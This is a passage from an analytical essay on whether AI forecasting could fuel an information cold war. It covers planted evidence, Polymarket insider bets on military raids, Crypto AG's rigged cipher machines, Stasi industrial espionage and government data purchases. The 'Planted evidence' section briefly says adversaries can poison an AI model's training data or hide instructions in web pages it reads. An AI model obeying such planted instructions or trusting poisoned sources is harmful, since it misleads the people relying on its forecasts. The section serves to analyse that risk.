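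Tossing a coin protects the defender only until the order goes out. Once the troops start moving, a satellite or an intercepted radio message can show which road they are taking, and an attacker who finds out in time always gets through. Faster sensing therefore helps the attacker even though better prediction could not. A government can also vary its patrols, but there are many things it can't randomise, such as where its ports are or whether its people need grain.

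Some opponents will do something that isn't in the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that when AI becomes good at solving a military problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts a similar difficulty that the computer scientist David Parnas raised in the 1980s about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing in advance what either looked like, and the enemy could change both on the day of battle. Today's models adapt far better than 1980s software, but they still have nothing to learn from until the new decoys appear.

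### Planted evidence

An AI forecaster relies on what its searches find, so an opponent can mislead it by planting reports. Suppose a system starts with a 10% chance that the other side has broken a ceasefire and then finds five reports of a violation. Each report is three times as likely to appear if there was a violation as if there wasn't. If the reports are independent, the probability should rise to 96%. If all five copy a single report, they count as one, and the probability should rise only to 25%. If that single report was planted and would have appeared either way, it isn't evidence of a violation, and the probability should stay at 10%.

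The system's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether it can trace reports to their origins. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Amyn Jan and Mitzi Perdue warn that AI systems treat repetition as proof and that Russia is trying to exploit this. They mention a Russian network that published more than six million coordinated articles in a year. That volume is good evidence that Russia is trying, but it does little to show that the method works. For that, they rely mostly on AI agents repeating one another's claims on an experimental forum, which is very different from a government's classified system.

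Most of the better AI forecasters combine several forecasts, but this gives little protection against a planted article if every run finds it. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on designing markets for humans and AI agents, recommends counting agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. Rival products can have the same problem if they run on the same underlying model. An opponent can also corrupt a model earlier, through its training data, or hide instructions to it in a web page it is likely to open.

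Better AI helps both the deceiver and the target. A capable system can trace a copied story to its original and compare it with satellite images, and a lie becomes harder to make convincing as the target gains more ways to check it. But the deceiver can often buy the same commercial models and test a forgery on them before releasing it. The target probably has the advantage in judging claims about tanks, which cameras can count, but loses it when the claims are about plans, which may leave very few traces.

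Deception can also do damage without anyone believing a lie. Suppose an honest source would report a violation 60% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't, while a planted source always reports one. A reader who initially thinks a violation is 10% likely should raise that to 25% after a report from a source known to be honest, but only to about 13% if the source is equally likely to be honest or planted. If the source was honest, the opponent's reputation for planting reports has removed most of the report's value.

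### Plans that nobody has made yet

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and is hiding, from mysteries, which nobody can yet answer. A spy could in principle have stolen Moscow's plan for buying American grain in 1972, but only after Moscow had decided how much to buy. Leaders may not know whether they would go to war over an ally until the crisis comes, so even a complete record of everything they have written and said might not answer the question.

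Forecasts about people can also change what they forecast, because governments and companies react to one another's moves. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* contrasts this with the weather, where carrying an umbrella won't keep the rain away, and concludes that social and political prediction will remain less accurate than weather forecasting.

In some cases no single forecast can be right. Suppose a neighbour will attack with 80% probability if a government leaves its border weak, and with 20% probability if it sends reinforcements. The government sends them only if its AI system puts the risk above 50%. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true risk 20%, and any other forecast makes it 80%. To be right, the system would have to forecast the risk under each decision, and conditional forecasts of this kind have been harder for AI.

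This also makes good warnings hard to recognise afterwards. If the system forecasts an 80% chance of attack, the government reinforces its defences, and the neighbour doesn't attack, the forecast gets a poor Brier score even though it may have prevented a war.

Someone with enough power can also make forecasts come true by controlling what people do. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as saying that you can be certain where a person will be tomorrow only if you force them to be there. A government that controls where people may travel can predict their movements very well without a sophisticated model. In such cases good information comes from having power, whereas the argument for an information cold war is mostly that good information leads to power.

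*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm uses AI to predict its competitors. Each firm lets an AI agent choose its business model from a catalogue that may contain trillions of options. The agent forecasts the results, picks an option, observes the outcome and updates its forecasts. Eventually the agents' predictions become nearly perfect, and each agent makes the best choices available given what it predicts.

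This is the most favourable result for the fourth premise, but the agents learn only from the options they try. A firm whose AI wrongly expects a price cut to start a price war will never cut its prices, so it will never discover the mistake. This outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium. A manager can disrupt it by adding a new idea to the catalogue, but managers who are making good profits have little reason to.

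Two states might predict each other's patrols, budgets and speeches almost perfectly for twenty years and still each be badly wrong about how the other would respond to an invasion, because neither has tried one. This matters a great deal for war because deterrence depends on these untested beliefs.

### Prediction and judgement

A government with a perfect forecast would still have to decide what to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information and judgement as deciding what outcomes are worth. Suppose two governments receive the same forecast that a ship has a 70% chance of carrying illegal missiles. One considers a wrongful boarding exactly as bad as a missed shipment, so it boards whenever the probability is above 50%. The other considers a wrongful boarding four times as bad and boards only above 80%. Only the first government boards this ship, because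 the two value the outcomes differently, and better AI doesn't remove that difference.

To predict whether the navy will board, a rival has to know the forecast, the threshold and perhaps which minister will win that day's argument about the threshold.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to make judgement more valuable, much as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. They sort military work by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement:

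| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The right-hand column has become outdated since 2020, more so than the bottom row. AI forecasters now match professionals on one-off political questions with few close precedents, so sparse data is less of an obstacle than it was.

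Lindsay took the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, which attributes the success of commercial AI to the institutions around it. Companies have plentiful data and many chances to train their systems, and they operate under laws that nearly everyone follows. A parcel firm makes millions of deliveries a year to customers who have no reason to give false addresses, while a military may fight only one major war in a generation, against an enemy that falsifies whatever information it can.

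Lindsay also joked that war "at machine speed" is ten years away and always will be. That prediction looks less safe now that NATO runs Maven on its classified network. But much of what Maven does, such as sorting images and keeping records, is orderly office work, the kind Lindsay expects military AI to handle. It is less clear how well such a system would perform after the enemy had jammed its sensors and destroyed half of its headquarters, and peacetime exercises can only partly test this.

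### Why nobody would pay for a perfect price

A further obstacle comes from incentives. In Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, published in 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz asked whether market prices could ever reflect everything that traders are able to find out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. It costs money to find out what a share is really worth.
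2. Traders who pay for this information buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high, which moves the price towards the share's real value.
3. If the price revealed everything they knew, other traders could learn it for free by looking at the price.
4. Those who paid would then earn no more than those who didn't, so everyone would stop paying.
5. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and anyone who does pay can make a profit.

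So neither situation can last. In a stable market, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, so that their extra profit just covers the cost of getting the information. The usual explanation is that noise, meaning trades unrelated to the share's value, hides the rest. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) gets a similar result without noise by changing the assumption about how traders treat risk.

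AI forecasters that copy prediction-market prices, as GPT-4.5 largely did on ForecastBench, already rely on information that others gathered. If every forecaster did that, the prices would soon contain too little information to be worth copying.

Grossman and Stiglitz also solve an example that shows what happens as information becomes cheaper. The return on a share has one part that a trader can discover by paying a cost *c*, and another part that nobody can discover at any price. When some traders pay and others don't, the market settles where

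1 − *ρ*² = (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

The left side is the share of the informed traders' knowledge that an outsider can't read off the price. On the right, *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by the variance of the undiscoverable part. If *n* is 1 and 2*ac* is 0.10, the price leaves out about 10.5% of what informed traders know. If AI halves the cost, that share falls to about 5.1%.

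On this account, cheap AI research could make prices reflect nearly everything traders can discover about an asset's return, though part of the return can't be discovered. But anyone who can see the price would share the benefit, and the leader's advantage would shrink as research got cheaper.

A newer paper, *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026), suggests that AI may also make prices worse at revealing new private information. If an investor's AI can already infer most of a company's sales from public reports, a private clue, such as strong orders discovered on a visit to a supplier, changes the forecast less, so the investor trades less on it and less of it reaches the price. In one version of the model, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls by about 16% once advanced AI arrives and investors retrain their systems. But people with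 weak tools learn more from the price than before, because it now contains analysis they couldn't do themselves.

Shimao also simulated a market in which neural networks learn and trade. As more traders adopted the stronger AI, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44%, though it stayed above zero. Some evidence from outside the simulations supports this. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data and a hypothetical private estimate for 50 cases. The newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the estimate, a small effect in the expected direction. *The Market Is the Reward* also cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but less well as more people adopted language models.

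Governments have no common price to look at, so this applies to them only loosely. But for them too, acting on information tends to reveal it. If the American delegates of 1921 had always stopped bargaining at exactly Japan's secret limit, Tokyo might have suspected that its codes had been broken. A state that uses its best intelligence freely may soon lose the source, so protecting the source means passing up some of the benefit.

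### Being ahead is enough

The best reply to these obstacles is that a competitor only has to know more than its rival, not have perfect information. Yardley's office found out one number that mattered, even though it could not foresee the future of naval warfare. The startup founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million used AI forecasts that were still often wrong.

This reply succeeds, but it works much better for contests made up of many decisions than for those that depend on one. A bettor who is right 60% of the time and makes 100 equal bets at even odds will finish ahead about 97% of the time. If the same bettor stakes everything on a single bet, they will lose it all 40% of the time. Trading, routine espionage and contract negotiations are like the hundred bets, while a surprise attack is closer to the single one. An attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would require near-certainty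 about the location of almost every weapon.

The argument for an information cold war can therefore survive without near-perfect information, provided that its supporters reword three of the five premises:

- **Premise 1:** AI decision support greatly raises what an actor can know about things that already exist and leave traces. It improves forecasts of other people's decisions by a smaller amount.
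- **Premise 2:** An actor that knows more can exploit those who know less, most reliably where it can act many times and survive its mistakes.
- **Premise 4:** The race can leave some competitors well ahead of others without bringing any of them close to perfect information.

The third premise, that rivals must keep up, can stay as it is for now, although Shimao's falling benefit from upgrades counts against it in markets. The fifth premise, about instability and concentrated power, also keeps its wording, but nobody will gain power by knowing everything, so any danger has to come from a real lead over rivals or from a mistaken belief in one. The mistaken belief may be worse, because a government that overestimates its own knowledge is more likely to risk everything on one decision.

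## Evidence from markets: profiting by knowing first

The second premise, that actors who know more can exploit those who know less, is easiest to test in markets, where gains are in dollars and trades are usually recorded. The most discussed recent cases come from Polymarket, the largest prediction market, where a few accounts bet on raids and air strikes shortly before they happened.

Polymarket's contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who spends $1,000 on "yes" shares at 7 cents each, a price that implies a 7% chance, receives about $14,300 if the event happens. Anyone can read the trades on a public blockchain, but the account names need not reveal the owners.

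### Raids, air strikes and well-timed bets

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before dawn on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Army master sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke had been involved in planning the raid since about 8 December. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account around 26 December, spent about $33,000 on about 13 "yes" bets on contracts such as Maduro being "out" by 31 January, and made a profit of about $410,000. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) puts the profit of the best-known Maduro account higher, at roughly $485,000.

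Prosecutors charged Van Dyke in April with commodities fraud, wire fraud and other offences. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, also brought its own case, its first insider-trading charges over contracts of this kind. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and the criminal trial opened in New York on 8 December. The defence argued in its opening that he used no nonpublic information and that nobody had yet ordered Maduro's seizure when he placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). The jury has not yet reached a verdict.

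Regardless of how the jury judges the second argument, a bettor in this market didn't need to know about a final order to expect a profit. At 7 cents a share, a bet is worth making if the true chance is above 7%. Someone who knew only that a raid was being prepared, and thought it 30% likely to happen in time, could expect to get back a little over $4 for every dollar bet.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Mitts and Ofir report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million from a contract on whether the United States would strike by that date. One of them, Magamyman, first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that large sums went into such bets between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, shortly before the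 strikes began at 06:15.

In May the blockchain analytics firm Bubblemaps said that nine accounts, which it believes are connected, had made $2.4 million from bets on American military action against Iran. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) first reported the finding, and Quartz (2026) adds that the accounts won 98% of more than 80 bets. These are analysts' suspicions about anonymous accounts, and nobody has shown what their owners knew. People traded over $529 million on the timing of the strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, so a few well-timed bets would have occurred by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for a 98% success rate, but it is more plausible if many of the bets were on the same few events, or if Bubblemaps noticed the accounts because they had won.

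Israel has gone further with prosecutions. In February its prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on the timing of Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran, according to Lazarus's *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* puts the winnings at $150,000 from four correct bets. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* covers two later cases. In May prosecutors charged an air force officer, who claimed in his defence that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling". By mid-August an air force major was under arrest on suspicion of breach of trust, a less serious allegation. The newspaper mentioned no convictions at that point.

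### Looking for a pattern

People notice these cases because the bets won, so the cases can't show how common the practice is. Estimating that requires looking at losing bets too.

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. An insider may know about only one event, so they scored each pairing of an account with a market separately, using five signals:

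- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the account's own bets elsewhere
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
- how far the account bet in a single direction

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. Of these, 69.9% made money, with a total profit of about $143 million. A comparison with randomly reshuffled data more or less ruled out chance. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts describes the method as "just a statistical screen" that cannot show whether anyone got their information improperly.

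The win rate is much less impressive than it sounds, because a person who only buys shares priced at 75 cents should win about 75% of the time without any special knowledge. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites figures from the full study that compare the flagged bets' results with the prices paid. The prices implied that 74.35% would win, and 75.03% did. Nearly all the advantage came from the pairs with the highest scores, which made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the lower-scoring pairs made $52.8 million less. But profitability is one of the five signals used in the score, so a high score partly reflects having won.

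The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) uses a simpler test. It covers all 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 and looks at long shots, defined as bets of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win.

| Type of market | Long shots that won |
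|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Politicians' speeches | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

The Collective acknowledges that insiders are only one possible explanation for the military figure. Bettors can also get lucky, or the crowd can be wrong. Polymarket bettors underestimated Donald Trump's chances in 2024, for example, so an unusual number of long-shot bets on that election paid off.

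Another problem with military markets is that one attack can settle many contracts at once. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, contracts with deadlines on the 21st, 22nd and 23rd all paid out, and 19 long-shot bets on them won. The 51.8% may therefore depend on a fairly small number of surprise attacks.

The Collective also found that in the last twelve hours before military markets closed, winning long shots usually outnumbered losing ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a contract on whether something will happen by a certain date closes early only if it happens, so every late "yes" bet before an early close wins. The Collective also counts back from when Polymarket settled the contract, which can be some time after the event, so some of the winners may have bet after reading the news.

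Its detailed study of the June 2025 strike avoids this last problem by leaving out bets made after the attack. Eight accounts made a combined $1.8 million from long shots. Four of them were right on at least 99% of their purchases and sold almost nothing before settlement, although most traders take some profit once the price has risen. Israel was already striking Iran, so the public could have foreseen an American attack, but the operation used decoy bombers and its exact day was much harder to predict.

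Insiders are probably a small part of the market. Macey and Enriques cite a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that identified 967 likely insider accounts out of about 1.72 million, with 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits. The count depends on the method. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites 1,950 suspect accounts from the same research team. Methods that look for suspicious track records can also miss a person who knows one secret and bets once.

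Gómez-Cram and colleagues also found that most of the accuracy of prices comes from about 3% of accounts. These traders are active in 78 markets on average, so they can hardly have inside sources in all of them. They process public information faster or better than others, notice when the prices of related contracts are inconsistent, and bet against the crowd's biases. The crowd's losses pay for this, much as Grossman and Stiglitz would have predicted.

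This is better evidence than the insider cases for the second premise as it applies to AI, because a language model can't join a special forces unit but can read public documents in 78 markets. The losers also keep trading. Akerlof's buyers walked away from sellers who knew more, whereas Polymarket users had traded $1.9 billion in military and defence markets by March 2026.

### What a bet gives away

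When asked about the Maduro bets, President Trump compared Van Dyke to Pete Rose, a baseball player who bet on his own team. Lazarus objects that Van Dyke's alleged bets made his team less likely to win, because anyone could see them.

A bet can leak a secret by moving the price. Suppose the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell, shows 10,000 "yes" shares for sale at 7 cents, 10,000 at 10 cents and 20,000 at 20 cents. A buyer who wants 40,000 shares at once pays $5,700, and the latest price is now 20 cents. An observer with no access to classified documents sees the price nearly triple without any news. A buyer could avoid this by spreading the purchases over a week, but someone who learns of an air strike the night before doesn't have time.

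The Irregular Warfare Initiative claims that the price of a Maduro contract rose from 7 to 38 cents in less than two hours, which would have given Maduro's guards about forty minutes to move him. There is no sign that the guards were watching the price, and the raid succeeded. Macey and Enriques report that Mitts and Ofir found that the insider bets on Maduro had no noticeable effect on the price. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the forty-minute figure deserves little weight.

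Still, a weak signal can be valuable if the precaution is easy to take. Suppose a leader faces a 7% chance of a raid, and a sudden price jump is five times as likely before a raid as at other times. After seeing a jump, the leader should put the chance at about 27%, which is high enough to justify sleeping in a different house.

People protecting secrets can also use market bets to detect leaks. Suspicious bets before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement alerted the organisers to a possible leak that they might not otherwise have noticed. Polymarket reported the Maduro bets to the American government.

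An opponent could also place false bets. In the example above, anyone willing to lose $5,700 could make an attack look imminent, and Lazarus warns that foreign intelligence services can manipulate these markets as easily as they can read them. Macey and Enriques argue that trading to distort a price is usually self-defeating. This seems right for an election, where thousands of people can notice a wrong price and profit by correcting it. Their argument is less convincing for a secret raid, because most people who know the truth aren't allowed to trade, and the deception may only have to last one night.

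If governments did this regularly, observers would learn to ignore the price, just as they discount a source that might be planted. A military worried about leaks might welcome that, since the decoy bets would hide the real ones.

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market whose prices it could use to forecast events in the Middle East. Congress stopped the project within days of the launch date because of objections to betting on terrorism and assassination. Private companies have since built similar markets, and every government can see their prices for free.

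### Coups, car parks and microseconds

Trading on state secrets is much older than Polymarket. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) studies multinational companies whose property had been nationalised by foreign governments and which stood to benefit if a coup backed by the United States succeeded, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The paper uses declassified documents to find the dates on which American officials secretly authorised the coups, then examines how the companies' share prices moved afterwards.

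The share price of a fully nationalised company rose on average 9% more than expected within four days of the top-secret authorisation of a coup, and more than 13% within 16 days. The authorisations accounted for more of the total gain than the coups themselves. There was no such effect for the Cuban operations, which were badly run and widely publicised. The number of coups is small, and share prices can't show who was trading, but the pattern is hard to explain unless somebody close to the decisions traded on them or told others. Even decades before modern AI, a careful reader of the stock pages in Tehran could in principle have noticed something.

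*On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter, Patatoukas and colleagues, 2025) studied satellite images of car parks at about 67,000 shops belonging to 44 American retailers. Data firms used image recognition to count the cars and sold the counts to investors. Buying a retailer's shares when its car parks were unusually full, and betting against them when the car parks were unusually empty, would have earned 4 to 5% in the three days around the company's quarterly results.

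These are calculated returns, before the cost of the data. But the study also found signs that sophisticated investors did use the information, at the expense of small investors who couldn't afford it, and that prices did not become more accurate before the results came out. This case fits the argument for an information cold war better than any of the betting cases, because the advantage came from collecting and processing information that others had left alone, not from a leak. Anyone with a satellite could see the car parks. AI makes this kind of collection and processing cheaper.

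A third study, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022), shows that even a very small advantage can be profitable. It examined races on the London Stock Exchange in which fast traders rush to accept an offer that new information has made out of date, while the offer's owner rushes to cancel it. Ordinary trading records show only who won. The study also used the messages from failed attempts, which made it possible to identify the losers and measure how close each race was.

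Races occurred about once a minute in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, and most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average prize was tiny, but the researchers estimate that the total comes to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for it through slightly worse prices, which cost them about 50 cents per $10,000 traded.

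AI in today's sense had little to do with these races, because a few microseconds is only enough time for very fast equipment to follow simple automatic rules. The winners learned the same facts as the losers, with no better understanding of the companies, but learned them first. Because this happened thousands of times a day, even a slight edge was reliable.

### Bots that follow the insiders

Nothing in the public accounts of the Maduro, Iran and Israeli cases suggests that the advantage came from AI. The people facing charges allegedly got their information through access to military secrets, and an AI forecaster working from the news could not have matched them.

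AI is used after insiders have placed their bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes trading bots that look for signs of insider betting and alert their users to make the same bet. Building such a tool doesn't always take a large company. A single entrepreneur built Insider Finder with some money from Polymarket, and it flagged suspicious trades ahead of the launch of OpenAI's web browser.

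Copying of this kind probably reduces what an insider can earn, because the followers push up the price. It also makes the leak worse, since one odd purchase in a quiet market is easy to miss, but a hundred bots copying it are easy to notice. The extra trades also make it harder for investigators to work out who started the buying. An intelligence service could run the same software without placing any bets. AI may therefore do more here to spread an information advantage than to create one.

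### Rules and their gaps

American law generally forbids trading on superior information only when the trader deceived someone or broke a duty, such as a promise of secrecy. Much of that law was designed for company shares, and the Van Dyke trial may help settle how well it fits bets on raids. Prosecutors say that the Maduro contracts are "inherently economic" and therefore count as swaps, a type of derivative that the CFTC oversees (Tupikova 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The question was still open when the trial began (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). The wire-fraud charge requires that the stolen information had commercial value to its owner, and a plan for a military raid may not have any, a difficulty that Mitts and Ofir raised before the indictment.

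Since 2010, the CFTC has had the power to block contracts on war, terrorism or assassination that it finds contrary to the public interest. Its June 2026 proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), would set new rules for making that judgement. KPMG (2026) points out that a contract could still trade before the CFTC's final decision, and that rules for blockchain markets may have to wait for a later proposal. Members of Congress and outside experts have proposed alternatives.

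| Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forbid federal officials and staff to bet on nonpublic information (Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act) | Other laws already cover soldiers, and foreign insiders are out of reach |
| Ban bets on war and government actions (BETS OFF Act) | Trading can move abroad, and the public loses the forecasts |
| Check every bettor's identity, and hold suspicious winnings until then (Anti-Corruption Data Collective) | An insider can tip off a friend |
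| Make platforms watch for insiders and hold them liable if they don't (Mitts and Ofir) | It works only on platforms that American regulators can reach |
| Require people with security clearances to disclose betting accounts (Irregular Warfare Initiative) | It relies on the honesty of the person who is hiding the account |

The offshore problem affects nearly all of these. Van Dyke allegedly used Polymarket's international market, which had agreed in 2022 to keep Americans out. According to Lazarus, users can get around the ban with just a cryptocurrency wallet and software that disguises their location. Lazarus proposes government sanctions on foreign exchanges that refuse to cooperate.

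Macey and Enriques would leave lawful informed traders alone, because their bets improve the forecasts, but would refuse to list contracts whose outcome a participant can influence or that strongly tempt people to disclose secrets. They compare this to the law against taking out life insurance on a stranger, since the buyer would profit from the death. For military operations, refusing to list such contracts looks like the best available idea, because it prevents secrets from leaking through them, while prosecution comes only after a secret is out.

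A milder version would limit how precise the contracts can be. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that "yes" shares cost 10 cents on average for a specific day and 43 cents for a period longer than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet makes a profit of $9,000 on the single-day contract and about $1,300 on the longer one. Vaguer contracts would give insiders much less reason to bet, though they would also be less useful to a shipping company that needs to know which week to avoid.

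These rules all apply to people who trade for private gain. A government that learns a rival's plans and uses them to move its ships or harden its bargaining position places no bet, and no market regulator has authority over it.

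## Evidence from espionage and purchased data

Governments rarely publish what they gain from their secrets, so testing the second premise outside markets means relying on leaked histories, captured archives and the occasional declassified report. The best-documented cases are a Swiss company's sale of rigged cipher machines, East German spying on Western industry, and American agencies' purchases from data brokers.

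### Crypto AG

From the 1950s until 2018, many governments protected their secret messages with machines from Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug. In June 1970 its founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, sold it to the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million. Neither the customers nor most of the staff knew. Journalists exposed the arrangement in February 2020 after obtaining internal documents from both services. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose writers advised the journalists on technical matters, explains in detail how it worked.

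The BND and the CIA hid their ownership of the company behind several layers. On paper, the company belonged to an entity that a Liechtenstein law firm had created. A German trust company stood behind that entity and believed it was acting for a federal property office. The property office passed the shares to the BND, which gave half of them to the CIA, so even the trust company did not know that Americans were involved. If anyone became suspicious, Siemens, the German electronics company, was ready to pose as the owner.

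An electronic cipher machine of that period used a secret key to produce a long stream of ones and zeros, which it mixed with the message. The receiver's machine had the same key, so it could produce the same stream and remove it. The message was safe as long as nobody else could work out the stream. The NSA designed streams for Crypto AG that looked random but that an expert who knew the design could break with enough computing power. Such a flaw is much harder to find than one that makes a machine secretly transmit its key. Only one Crypto AG product, a voice encryptor, appears to have done that.

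By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG. In 1988 it deciphered 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, decrypted messages showed that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. These figures probably come from the CIA's own history of the project, whose writers had reason to present it well, and the 29% is a counterfactual estimate. Even if the real gain was half as large, few intelligence operations can have produced more.

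But Crypto AG gave an advantage mostly over weaker states. The known targets include Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia and several NATO allies, but not China or the Soviet Union, which had changed all its ciphers in 1948. The case is therefore strong evidence that a powerful state can learn the secrets of less careful ones, but it provides little evidence about evenly matched rivals.

An agency that learns a secret also may not act on it. In the 1970s, six South American dictatorships jointly hunted down their opponents in a campaign called Operation Condor, which they coordinated on Crypto AG machines, as the National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) recounts. Dobson's *Operation Rubicon* (2020) reports that the CIA and the BND knew a great deal about the abuses and did nothing to stop them, for reasons that remain unclear. They may have feared losing the source or had other priorities.

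### Why the customers stayed

Crypto AG's customers repeatedly became suspicious. In June 1979 the Argentine navy found a weakness in its machines and summoned the company's chief executive to Buenos Aires. The Argentines accepted his offer of a repair, which the NSA had designed and could still break. According to Crypto Museum, they really wanted to read their neighbours' messages, and a promise that the company wouldn't tell those neighbours about the flaw.

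After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina learned that the British and Americans had broken its ciphers. Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician at Crypto AG who was secretly working with intelligence agencies, blamed old voice scramblers and insisted that the company's digital machines were secure, and Argentina kept buying them.

Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in March 1992. He did not know that the CIA and the BND secretly owned the company. The BND paid his $1 million bail, but when he got home he told journalists that the machines were rigged. The affair helped persuade the BND to sell its half to the CIA, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published much of the story. The company survived for another two decades.

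Even after so many warnings, these customers were very slow to switch suppliers, partly because they had few alternatives. Western intelligence services owned or influenced most of the other manufacturers, and they spread damaging stories about Gretag, a Swiss competitor whose encryption they couldn't break. The operation declined mainly because strong encryption became public knowledge and was built into ordinary software, so governments no longer needed a specialist supplier.

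Other intelligence services benefited without paying for the company. According to SecurityWeek, Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 who was behind it. Swissinfo reports that the intercepts helped Switzerland during a hostage crisis in Libya.

### What stolen know-how was worth

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of the information its foreign sources sent. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* puts the total for 1970 to 1989 at 189,725 pieces of information, or about 26 a day. The records include each item's arrival date and its source's code name.

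Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate what the spying was worth. They compared the amount of stolen information each branch of industry received with its total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain. Economists use this as a rough measure of know-how and efficiency. If the branches that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts, espionage may be the reason.

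The branches that received more information did catch up faster. Without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. For example, if the East was half as productive as the West, it would have been only about 43% as productive without the spying. According to ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, the study also estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information, roughly the difference between an average branch and a well-supplied one, narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

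This comparison can mislead if the Stasi chose its targets for reasons related to their future growth. If East Germany was already investing heavily in computers when it sent spies to steal computer designs, the industry might have improved anyway. If the spies concentrated on industries that were falling behind, the estimate could be too low. East German production figures may also be unreliable, because factory managers had reason to exaggerate them. The 13.3% figure suggests that the effect was substantial, but it is not precise.

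The study also found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. A service that receives 26 items a day would therefore gain a lot from a quick way to spot the best ones, but it would still need informants to obtain them.

In this case, the theft helped the side that was behind. The West German companies kept their designs but lost part of their lead. This complicates the second premise, because an actor with less know-how can sometimes exploit one with more. Espionage can also let rivals stay close without matching the leader's research. Copying has limits, however, and East Germany remained much less productive than the West until reunification in 1990.

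### Data that anyone can buy

Many phone apps contain code that sends the phone's location to a data company. Websites and online advertising auctions reveal more about the phone's owner. Data brokers combine this information with public records and sell it to companies and governments, including American intelligence agencies.

In January 2022 a panel of advisers reported on these purchases to the US Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies and offices. The director's office released a partly declassified version in June 2023. The report, ODNI (2022), describes several purchases:

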